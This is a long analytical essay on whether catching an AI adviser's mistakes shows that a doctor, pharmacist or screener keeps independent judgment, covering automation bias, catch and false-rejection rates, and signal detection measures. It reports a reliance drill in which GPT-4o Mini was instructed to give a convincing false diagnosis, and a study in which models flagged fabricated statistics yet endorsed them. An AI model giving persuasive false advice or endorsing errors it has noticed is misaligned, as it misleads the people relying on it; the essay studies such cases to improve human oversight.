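# Catching an AI adviser's mistakes as evidence of retained human judgment

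## What it means to catch an adviser's mistake

One way to find out whether a doctor who takes advice from an AI system still judges for herself is to watch what she does when the advice is wrong. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, give an example of wrong advice. A 35-year-old woman has become increasingly short of breath. Her lungs are clear and her pulse is regular. Her second heart sound, which comes from two valves closing almost together, is widely split, so the doctor hears two closures with a gap between them. Asked to choose the disorder from a list of five, the language model GPT-4o Mini picked aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the heart and the aorta, explaining that this condition makes the heart work harder and so changes the timing of its sounds. The right answer is atrial septal defect,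 a hole in the wall between the heart's two upper chambers. GPT-4o Mini typically gets this question right, but Hunter and colleagues had instructed it to give a false answer and to make the explanation as convincing as possible.

If the doctor strikes the answer out, she may have compared it with what she knows about heart sounds and found that it did not fit. She might also strike out most of what the system offers, in which case we learn very little about her knowledge of hearts from the rejection. If she lets the answer stand, she may not have read beyond the first line, which would be approval without judgment. She may have read every word and not known better, which would be a limit of her training, or she may have settled on aortic stenosis herself before she looked at the screen. We cannot separate these explanations with one case. We need a series of cases, most of them with correct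 advice, and some idea of how the doctor does without advice.

### Holding authority and exercising judgment

The worry that prompts the test is older than AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include company boards swayed by top executives, and top executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she will refrain if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, which gives the subordinate real authority.

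Their model makes this exact. The superior learns what each possible project would bring her with probability E, and the subordinate learns the same facts with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes the project he likes best and she approves it. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests coincide. If neither is informed, nothing happens. With g(E) as the cost of informing herself, her expected payoff is

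U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term covers the decisions she makes, and the second covers the decisions she only signs. Her formal authority is the same in both, but E varies, and a superior with too many matters to handle has little time to learn about any of them. Aghion and Tirole wrote about subordinates with interests of their own. An AI system may give bad advice without having any such interests, but the person who receives it is in much the same position. If she has no independent knowledge of the case, she endorses the bad proposals along with the good.

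The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if the human operator accepts the output mainly because an automated system produced it. Some authors call it "quasi-automation" when a person formally makes a decision under the influence of a system's recommendation. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, and concern grew that it was effectively making the decisions.

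But how often people follow the advice does not show whether they are using their own judgment. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a possible sign of trust and also as a reason for doubt. If the system was right 95% of the time, officers who examined every case and rejected only the bad recommendations would agree with it 95% of the time, but so would officers who examined nothing and overruled one recommendation in twenty at random.

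The power to overrule is also not enough by itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists that power as one of four conditions for effective oversight. The person also needs adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to stay attentive and act on her decisions, and intentions that fit the role. Catching a mistake in practice generally depends on all four, so a missed mistake doesn't show which one was lacking. Between 2014 and 2019, staff in Poland's public employment service could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An employee there who saw a wrong classification and let it stand had exercised judgment that a record of overrides would not show.

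### The four outcomes

The *principal* is the person who receives advice and has the authority to decide. The *adviser* is the system or person that recommends an answer or action to her. A *catch* occurs when the principal rejects, corrects or flags advice that is wrong. A tester needs an *answer key*, a set of right answers worked out independently, to identify wrong advice and score the principal's decisions.

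Advice is either right or wrong, and the principal either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for a doctor who has reviewed 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 162 (correct acceptances) | 18 (false rejections) | 180 |
| Advice is wrong | 8 (misses) | 12 (catches) | 20 |
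| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the principal catches, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects, here 18 of 180, or 10%. The doctor agreed with the adviser in 170 of 200 cases, or 85%. A colleague who rejects 15% of recommendations without reading any of them would also agree 85% of the time, but his catch rate and false rejection rate would both be 15% on average, because he rejects right and wrong advice equally often. A third doctor who rejects everything would catch every mistake but also reject all the correct advice. The catch rate should therefore be read alongside the false rejection rate. With both rates, one can measure separately how well a person distinguishes wrong advice from right (her sensitivity) and how readily she rejects advice of either kind (her response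 bias). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) takes this approach to oversight.

Other papers use different names for the same cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes a traditional scheme in which a miss is "over-reliance" and a false rejection is "under-reliance". The terms "hit" and "false alarm" are more confusing, because papers apply them to opposite corners of the table. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models, a hit is the rejection of an error and a false alarm is the rejection of a correct recommendation. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is the acceptance of correct advice and a false alarm is the acceptance of wrong advice. So a false alarm rate of 40% means in the first paper that overseers rejected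 40% of the correct recommendations, and in the second that people accepted 40% of the wrong advice. The second paper also counts only cases in which the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

The mistakes come from two sources. A *planted error* (or seeded error) is one that a tester who knows the right answer puts into the advice on purpose, as with the answer about the split heart sound. A *natural error* is one the adviser makes by itself. Google's May 2024 paper introducing its medical AI, Med-Gemini, contained a natural error. The system had named a part of the brain, the "basilar ganglia", that does not exist. The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery. According to Tangermann, in *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia*, nobody caught the error for more than a year.

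A tester who plants an error already has the answer key for that case, although she still has to check that the advice she left alone was right. For a natural error, someone has to find out the truth afterwards, for example from a biopsy or a panel of specialists. Until then, the error is counted as correct advice in the table's upper row, and a principal who rightly rejects it is scored as making a false rejection.

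### Automation bias

Approval in place of judgment is usually called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or thinking for oneself. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that Sterz and colleagues repeat. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the medical case, in which a clinician accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for evidence that would confirm it, perhaps handing responsibility for the decision to the machine. A clinician who does this still has formal authority over the decision but has stopped using it.

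*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. A *commission error* happens when a person follows a machine's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite signs that it is wrong. An *omission error* happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the machine failed to detect it.

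The doctor who hears the split heart sound but writes down "aortic stenosis" on the model's word makes a commission error. *Black Box Warning*, on the use of language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes another possible case, in which a doctor follows the model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. Omission errors are easiest to picture with software that checks prescriptions, the setting of *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. A doctor orders two drugs that are dangerous together, the software shows no alert, and she signs. She might have looked the combination up if she had been working on paper.

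In the prescribing case, the system showed no recommendation. If catch rates are to cover omissions, a warning system's silence has to count as advice that nothing is wrong, and a principal who spots the problem unprompted has caught a mistake. A test that plants only false statements therefore misses the half of automation bias that involves omissions.

### Why the comparison is with people working alone

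The doctor in the table missed 8 of 20 wrong recommendations. Whether that is a sign of lost judgment depends on what she would have done without the adviser. Hunter and colleagues make the same comparison when they define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. Her result should therefore be compared with the *unaided baseline*, which is how well the same people, or comparable ones, do the task with no advice.

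Suppose that each of her 12 rejections led her to the right diagnosis, and that comparable doctors who see the same 20 patients without advice get 16 right. She then got four fewer right than expected, and the bad advice accounts for the difference. If the comparable doctors also get only 12 right, the bad advice did not lower her score on balance. Her misses then suggest that the cases were hard or that she didn't know enough, and teaching her to be more suspicious of the machine would not help much.

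For omission errors, a tester can simply give the same unannounced problem to people with an aid and people without one, then compare the results. Commission errors are slightly harder to compare because, as Skitka points out, they are logically possible only where there is an aid to obey. But people working alone can still reach the same wrong answer, so the tester should subtract their rate of doing so from the rate among people with the aid.

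A finer version of the baseline asks the principal for her own answer first, then shows her the advice, then lets her revise. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight combinations that result when the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. These combinations separate misses that the plain table lumps together. A doctor who first wrote "atrial septal defect" and switched to "aortic stenosis" after seeing the advice gave up a correct judgment. A doctor who had already written "aortic stenosis" before seeing the same advice misses the same error, but the advice did not change her answer. The traditional scheme calls both over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses that term only for the doctor who switched, and uses "correct self-reliance" for one who starts out right, gets wrong advice and keeps her answer.

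From these counts comes a measure with the name *relative self-reliance*. Of the cases in which the principal was right at first and the advice was wrong, it is the share in which she did not move:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance).

If the doctor in the table had the right answer at first for 16 of the 20 patients and kept it for 12, her relative self-reliance is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%, against a catch rate of 60%. Four of her eight misses were mistakes she would have made without the advice. But measuring relative self-reliance requires her to answer before seeing the advice, and a person who has just committed to an answer may read the advice differently from one who sees the advice first, as most people at work do.

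### What remains to settle

The value of a catch rate as evidence of retained judgment depends partly on what it measures and how it is obtained. Attention, knowledge and plain suspicion can all produce a catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical testing, which takes considerable resources. Obtaining a catch rate requires empirical testing. Someone has to plant errors or find natural ones, and establish the right answers.

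It remains unclear how well the measure holds as advisers improve. The comparison with people working alone assumes that they can do the task reasonably well without help. An adviser more competent than the person it advises will sometimes be wrong about things on which that person has no view.

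## Why catching mistakes might show independent judgment, and when it does not

A teacher who suspects one pupil of copying from another looks for shared mistakes. Two pupils who work separately will often reach the same right answer, but seldom the same wrong one. The case for treating catches as evidence of judgment turns this reasoning around:

1. A person who merely copies advice also copies its errors.
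2. This person received wrong advice and did not copy the errors.
3. So something other than the advice shaped her decisions.
4. That something was her own judgment of the cases.

If "merely copies" means accepting every recommendation, the claim about copiers is true by definition. But it then leaves out the colleague who rejects 15% of recommendations without reading them. He escapes some errors by luck. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival experts, has a term that covers him: a *non-discriminating reflector* is as likely to follow another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Goldman wanted to know how much a second expert's agreement should add to our confidence in the first. His answer depends on a ratio, which carries over to advice:

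P(principal accepts, given that the advice is right) ÷ P(principal accepts, given that the advice is wrong).

Learning that the principal accepted a recommendation multiplies the odds that it is right by this ratio. The doctor who reviewed 200 recommendations accepted 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so her ratio is 2.25. The odds that a recommendation was right were 9 to 1 before she saw it, and about 20 to 1 among those she accepted. Her colleague accepts 85% of right and wrong recommendations alike, which gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence for his views. The same would be true if each follower had only a 40% chance of agreeing, as long as that chance was the same for his true and false beliefs.

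The argument therefore holds only if the principal accepts wrong advice less often than right advice. To show this, a tester needs a reliable answer key and must know that the principal saw the advice before she decided. A doctor who never saw the AI's advice will also differ from it where it is wrong, but she has judged only the patient and not the advice.

Goldman describes two ways that one person can agree with another and still have been in a position to disagree. They may have reached the same view independently, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event, or the first may have followed the other's reasoning but considered objections that the other had not thought of. A doctor uses her own judgment in the first way if she diagnoses a hole in the heart before she reads the model's answer, and in the second if she tests the model's explanation against what she knows about heart sounds.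 But a ratio above 1 shows only that the decision depended on something that varies with the truth, which need not be the principal's judgment.

### Catches that need no judgment

A person who distrusts every answer will catch some mistakes. Such blanket suspicion is easy to detect in a test that includes plenty of correct advice, but much harder to detect in records of ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 368,644 exchanges with AI assistants, and found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70%. Those users may have met a run of bad answers, or they may dispute whatever they read. The classification did not cover whether they were right.

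Someone who is selectively suspicious can also have a low false rejection rate. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. If a tester happens to plant inflated rankings mostly among those applicants, he will catch many of them. He will also wrongly reject some of those applicants, but correctly accepting the rankings of everyone else will lower his false rejection rate. He makes his own decisions, but bases them on race rather than the applicants' merits.

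Planted errors can also be recognizable by details unrelated to the mistake itself. Suppose a tester types "mg" in the altered recommendations, where the system always writes "milligrams". A pharmacist who notices this can reach a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0% without checking any doses. The same cue would fail on natural errors, which the system formats like everything else. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, notes that a fabricated reference has the same typography as a real one.

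Surface signs are sometimes informative. Goldman allows a novice to infer expertise from the way people argue, for instance when one expert rebuts every point and the other never does. He trusts quickness and smoothness less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. A doctor who distrusts a report full of slips is making a similar judgment, but it is about the source. That judgment is also shaky when the source is a language model. Kubsch argues that training models towards what readers prefer produces fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is correct.

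The hardest case to classify is the doctor who pastes every recommendation into a second AI model and always follows its answer. She may catch most errors and reject little correct advice, and her patients may well benefit. But she is a blind follower of the second model, so she repeats its mistakes, and her ratio reflects its ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports more than a million trials with six models, which reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. The models endorsed the source even when they had flagged the fabrication in their reasoning. A doctor who asks the second model to summarise the evidence, instead of asking about one figure, might get a summary that treats the error as valid.

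Kubsch counts using an AI to chase up a citation, or checking a claim with a textbook or a teacher, as proper scrutiny, provided that the person judges what comes back. A doctor who consults a second model could ask a third to assess it, but someone still has to accept or reject the third model's output. For this reason Kubsch calls delegating the final judgment self-defeating, though not strictly impossible. A tester would have to plant errors in the second opinion too, to distinguish a doctor who weighs it from one who obeys it. Many users do not even consult a second system. The checks that Biswas and Lin could observe, such as "Are you sure?", went back to the assistant that had given the answer, though users may also have checked elsewhere.

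### Judgment that catches nothing

A patient accepts a wrong diagnosis from a cardiologist who has treated her well for ten years. She has missed an error, but it would be odd to say she used no judgment. The philosopher John Hardwig describes a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, arguing that the layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion but may have her own reasons for believing that the expert's reasons are good.

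Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may become plain to everyone later. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, someone who has no idea how to repair an air conditioner can tell that it works again. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally have access to such records. A juror, for instance, cannot research the expert witnesses.

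*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, distinguishes between assessing an issue for oneself and assessing the people who testify about it. A catch rate counts only correct verdicts on the issue, so a layperson who put effort into choosing a reliable adviser gets no credit for that choice when the adviser makes a mistake.

It is less clear whether this defence extends to AI advisers. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) notes that Goldman later counted algorithms such as Google's search engine as experts. Kubsch replies, in effect, that readers lack most of the usual evidence about a source when the source is a language model, because it stakes no reputation on a claim and has no interests for them to weigh. Track records still seem to provide evidence. A hospital can compare a model's answers with later biopsies, and a doctor who has studied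 the results has grounds for accepting the model's answers where it does well, even when one turns out to be wrong. Kubsch similarly accepts that a reader who trusts a claim her knowledge gives her no reason to doubt is well calibrated even if the claim proves false. It can also be rational not to check at all when the likely errors don't justify the time and effort.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) explain in *Epistemic Vigilance* how people can trust others and still monitor them. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also track each other's movements, mostly unconsciously, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. On this account, vigilance is compatible with trust but not with blind trust. People check whether a source is competent and means well, and whether the content fits what they already believe.

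When a trusted source contradicts something you believe, you have to doubt either the source or your belief. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you must either trust Lucy less or become less sure that Gil is a doctor. A doctor who expects a septal defect and reads "aortic stenosis" in the model's answer faces the same choice. She may recall that the model was right about her last fifty heart patients and conclude that her own memory is at fault. She noticed the conflict and weighed it but decided wrongly, and her miss is recorded the same way as that of a doctor who never read the answer.

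People seem able to weigh sources in this way. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds took an informant's past accuracy into account, and *Under the Influence* (2026) summarises other research that found people skilled at tracking accuracy. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has questioned the basic tenets of their 2010 paper, and Sperber replied in 2013, defending the role of vigilance in keeping communication stable over evolution. The doctor's case depends only on the much weaker claim that people sometimes compare a source's record with their own beliefs.

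Other principals see the error clearly and let it stand. The four conditions for effective oversight in Sterz and colleagues help to sort these cases:

- **Causal power.** The principal may have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object in an office that ignores objections. Or the interface may offer the override for only a split second.
- **Epistemic access.** She may sense that a recommendation is wrong but lack the information to say why, or not know which action would put it right.
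- **Self-control.** She may have the knowledge and the power but be too exhausted to act on them.
- **Fitting intentions.** A manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates may recognise an unfair ranking and leave it alone, because the only remedy is to invite people who look less suitable. Someone who has to file a report after each override may keep quiet if she expects to have no good explanation.

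When people notice an error but lack the power or motive to act on it, a tester who looks only at final decisions will wrongly conclude that they missed it. Since flagging an error counts as a catch, a confidential way to flag errors would reveal some of these catches. It would not help people who lacked information, because their doubts may never have become definite enough to report.

### How far the argument goes

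Chance does not explain a good score over a long series. A person who rejects 15% of recommendations at random would catch 12 or more of 20 errors about once in 200,000 attempts. Correcting an error is stronger evidence than just rejecting it. After the doctor strikes out "aortic stenosis" from a list of five disorders, a person who was only suspicious and guessed among the remaining four would find the septal defect one time in four. A tester can also address the other known explanations for a good score by including correct advice, giving right and wrong advice the same format, and finding out whether the principal consults another system.

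Researchers can't easily get comparable evidence by asking people about themselves. Kubsch points out that questionnaires record what people say they tend to do, and that people have nothing to report about a check they never made. Asking people to evaluate an answer creates a different problem, because the instruction prompts a check they might not make in everyday use. An unannounced error avoids both problems.

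Even if copiers miss errors, missing errors does not prove that someone is copying. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise* describes a study in the medical journal *BMJ* in which researchers inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to peer reviewers. A few reviewers commented on four or five, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none. Their whole task was to judge the paper, and they had no recommendation to defer to, so automation bias cannot explain why they missed errors. They may have lacked time, skill or interest.

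Whether people catch an error may also depend on whether it matters to them. Sperber and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Daniel Gilbert showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true, which suggested that people accept a statement first and check it afterwards. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. A test that uses cases without consequences could therefore make people seem less vigilant than they are at work.

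If the principal catches most of the adviser's mistakes, rarely rejects good advice, and cannot use the obvious shortcuts, that is fairly good evidence that she was judging the cases in the test. A low catch rate is weak evidence that she was not, unless we also know how well she does without the adviser, whether she could act, and what reasons she had for trusting it. If those reasons are strong, pressing her to catch more mistakes could lead her to reject good advice.

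### Errors of fact, inference, omission and aim

A high score is also weak evidence that a person can catch kinds of error the test left out. Suppose the breathless patient now has the right diagnosis, and the adviser recommends open surgery to close the hole. The advice contains an *error of fact* if it lists her blood oxygen as 88% when her chart shows 98%.

In an *error of inference*, the stated facts are true but do not support the conclusion. In a physics example from Kubsch, a student asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, and the AI answers that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some energy is lost. Gravity does do negative work on the way up, but it returns all of that energy on the way down. The ball loses energy when it deforms against the floor.

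An *error of omission* leaves out a fact that would change the decision, for instance that surgeons can close many such holes through a catheter. It is the adviser's mistake, though it can lead the principal into an omission error in Skitka's sense. An *error of aim* is a recommendation that serves the wrong goal. For example, the advice might maximise expected years of life for a patient who cares more about avoiding a long recovery.

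The principal needs different knowledge or skills to catch each of these errors. Goldman says that a novice usually lacks some of an expert's premises, cannot easily judge whether they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the considerations that would defeat it. Those gaps correspond to errors of fact, inference and omission, respectively. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice. In Sperber and colleagues' account, people check a message against the few beliefs it brings to mind, and an unmentioned option brings none to mind.

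Errors of aim can remain when a principal gets all the facts right. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Everything she says about the print may be true, yet her advice to buy it may serve her more than the buyer. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader could check every figure in a company-sponsored report, find no mistake, and still accept a conclusion influenced by the sponsor's interests.

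In an invented example, a head teacher uses an AI system to choose between two applicants, whom it scores out of ten on subject knowledge and classroom skill. Ana has 9 and 4, and Ben has 5 and 9. The system gives knowledge a weight of 0.7 and classroom skill 0.3. It has also misread Ana's knowledge score as 6, so it gives her a total of 5.4 against Ben's 6.2 and recommends Ben. The head teacher catches the misreading, Ana's total rises to 7.5, and the head teacher hires her.

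But the school cares more about classroom skill, and with the weights reversed Ben wins by 7.8 to 5.5. The head teacher caught every factual error but still hired the wrong person by her own standards, because she corrected the scores and kept the system's weights. If she had missed the misreading, she would have hired the right person. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate, better information of this kind does not change α, the overlap between the two parties' interests.

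A tester could easily plant a misread score and know that it was wrong. The weights, however, rarely have an agreed answer key. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis, but no later event settles how much a school should value classroom skill. 1000-Word Philosophy lists as an open question whether experts on ethics or justice exist. If the tester writes the key herself, she scores the principal on agreement with her own aims, and a principal who sincerely holds different aims will appear to have missed an error.

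Sometimes a standard already exists, such as a law or policy against ranking applicants by race, or a patient's record of what she wants. Experimenters can also build a known bias into recommendations and measure how far people's choices follow it. In other cases, the tester could ask the head teacher to write down her weights before she sees any advice, then compare them with the weights implied by her decisions. If the two differ, the system may have replaced her aims with its own, but the comparison would look the same if she had read its reasons for valuing subject knowledge and found them convincing.

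## How to score a catch rate

Two pharmacists, Clara and David, each review 100 doses that an AI system has recommended, 20 of which are wrong. Each catches 16 of the wrong doses, a catch rate of 80%. But Clara rejects only 8 of the 80 correct doses, or 10%, while David rejects 56 of them, or 70%. As a result, Clara is right two times in three when she rejects a dose, and David is right less than one time in four.

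Most comparisons are harder than this one. Suppose a colleague, Elena, catches 18 of the 20 wrong doses and rejects 24 of the 80 correct ones. She catches more errors than Clara but also rejects more good advice. She may be better at seeing errors, or she may just be more inclined to reject advice.

Counting correct decisions isn't enough to measure retained judgment, because it favours people who accept everything when most advice is right. The doctor with the 200 recommendations decided correctly in 174 cases, or 87%. Someone who accepted all 200 without reading them would have decided correctly in 180, or 90%.

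### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, can separate the two explanations. It assumes that evidence is noisy. The wrong doses recommended to Clara make her more suspicious on average than the correct ones, but some wrong ones look ordinary and some correct ones look odd. Her suspicion therefore forms two overlapping bell curves, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice. She rejects a dose when her suspicion passes a threshold.

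The simplest version of the theory gives both curves the same spread. Measure suspicion in standard deviations, and put the average for correct advice at 0. The average for wrong advice is then the distance between the curves, written d′ ("d-prime"). Call the threshold t. The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

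z(false rejection rate) = −t

z(catch rate) = d′ − t

and subtracting the first line from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate).

This is the usual measure of sensitivity. The measure of response bias, c, is the distance from the threshold to the point midway between the two curves:

c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)].

A positive c means the person is reluctant to reject advice, and a negative c means she rejects it readily. Clara's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and David's is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32.

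| | Clara | David | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches, out of 20 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| False rejections, out of 80 | 8 | 56 | 24 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Clara and David have equal catch rates, but David can barely tell wrong doses from right ones. On these figures, Elena catches more errors because she has a lower threshold for rejecting a dose, not because she is better at telling wrong doses from right ones. The man who rejects 15% of everything without reading it has a d′ of 0.

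A test with only 20 wrong recommendations gives a rough estimate of d′. The approximate 95% intervals are 1.4 to 2.9 for Clara, −0.4 to 1.0 for David and 1.0 to 2.6 for Elena, so the test can distinguish Clara from David but not from Elena. Perfect scores need a correction because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual one is to add half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. After that correction, a perfect record gives a d′ of about 4.5 on 20 wrong and 80 correct recommendations but about 3.4 on 5 wrong and 20 correct ones, a difference due entirely to the length of the test.

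Langer and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. They group the influences on sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person.

The distinction between d′ and c matters most when someone wants to improve a poor catch rate. If Clara's hospital found that she had a low d′, it could give her better information about patients or more training. If she had a good d′ and a high c, more training in pharmacology would do little. She would already be noticing many of the mistakes but letting them pass, perhaps because every rejection means a phone call to an irritated doctor.

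Software design can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems built around hypotheses, which set out evidence for the person to weigh. It argues that two designs can lead to the same accuracy and rate of agreement but change how much evidence people demand, and therefore which mistakes people make. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this. A hospital that compared two designs by accuracy alone would miss such a shift.

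Signal detection theory fits advice best when the person receiving it only has to confirm or reject it. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments of this kind, in which people validated information that an AI system had extracted. A doctor who can also write in her own diagnosis has more than two options, so a tester who scores her with d′ has to decide whether rejecting a wrong diagnosis and then writing in another wrong one counts as a catch.

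### Scoring errors of fairness

Langer and colleagues note that a tester has to choose a standard before she can score unfairness, the same difficulty as with the head teacher's weights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a system that selects candidates for job interviews, whose provider states its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether the person who oversees the system at another company has to accept the provider's interpretation of fairness.

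Suppose the provider requires at least 30% of the candidates on a list to come from minority groups, and the system proposes a list with 25%. The list meets the company's own standard, which is that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. If the overseer rejects the list, she has made a catch by the provider's standard and a false rejection by the company's. The same decisions could give her a high d′ by one standard and a d′ near zero by the other.

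*Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. That is too pessimistic for a misread blood test, because a tester can plant the error and count how many people catch it. The conclusion is more persuasive for questions of fairness, where experts would have to debate which answers are correct before anyone could count the errors caught.

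### The dispute over rare errors

A good measure of sensitivity should stay the same when a person only becomes more willing to reject. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested whether d′ stays the same. They gave 31 professional airport screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. The screeners judged some images as they would at work, and for the others they could clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless.

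Sterchi and colleagues excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the remaining 21, the stricter rule raised the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. The catch rate for items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, while average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. For unfamiliar items, the catch rate rose from 58% to 71% and d′ fell from 1.63 to 1.27. Taken at face value, the drop in d′ means that asking screeners to be more careful made them worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

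Eye-tracking made it less likely that the instruction had changed how well screeners searched. Their eyes landed on the prohibited item in about the same share of dangerous bags under both rules, between 71% and 74%. The instruction seems to have changed how they made decisions about what they saw.

A likelier explanation is that the two bell curves have different widths. Some prohibited items are obvious and others are very hard to recognise, so suspicion varies more among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. A related measure, dₐ, allows for this:

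dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s·z(false rejection rate)],

where s is the spread of the curve for correct advice (here, harmless bags) divided by the spread of the curve for wrong advice (dangerous bags). If s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. With s at 0.6, a value from earlier experiments, dₐ did not change significantly for either kind of item. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s from the confidence ratings of 122 screeners and got an average of 0.54.

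Wrong advice plausibly varies in the same way, from a dose a hundred times too high to one slightly too high for a patient with weak kidneys. The choice of measure can then change who looks better. With s at 0.5, Elena scores 2.0 and Clara 1.9, although Clara scores higher on d′.

The problem is worst when errors are rare. Sterchi and colleagues put targets in half of their images, but they review experiments in which other researchers varied how often targets appeared. As targets became rarer, people in several of these experiments caught a smaller share of them and raised false alarms less often, and the results fell along a line with s at about 0.6. In that pattern, d′ rises as targets get rarer, even though people are no better at telling targets from non-targets. A tester who compared Clara's d′ on a test with 20% errors to her d′ at work, where 2% of the advice is wrong, could conclude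 that she judges better at work.

Other experiments do not fit this pattern, since one found a lower d′ with rare targets and a few found no significant change. The corrected measure also gives misleading scores for people with little sensitivity. With s at 0.5, the man who rejects 15% of everything at random scores −0.7, as if he were worse than chance, and David's score more than doubles to 0.7. Sterchi and colleagues therefore suspect that s moves back towards 1 as sensitivity falls.

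They advise starting with the two raw rates. If one person has more catches and fewer false rejections than another, those rates are enough to show who discriminates better. They recommend calculating sensitivity only when one person has more of both, once with s at 1 and once with s at 0.5. If both calculations rank the two people the same way, the ranking is fairly safe, but they don't rank Clara and Elena the same way. The tester could also ask for a confidence rating after each decision and treat each level of confidence as a possible threshold. This shows how catches vary with false rejections across thresholds, without assuming a value for s. It requires more cases, and it assumes that people's ratings predict what they would do if they moved their threshold.

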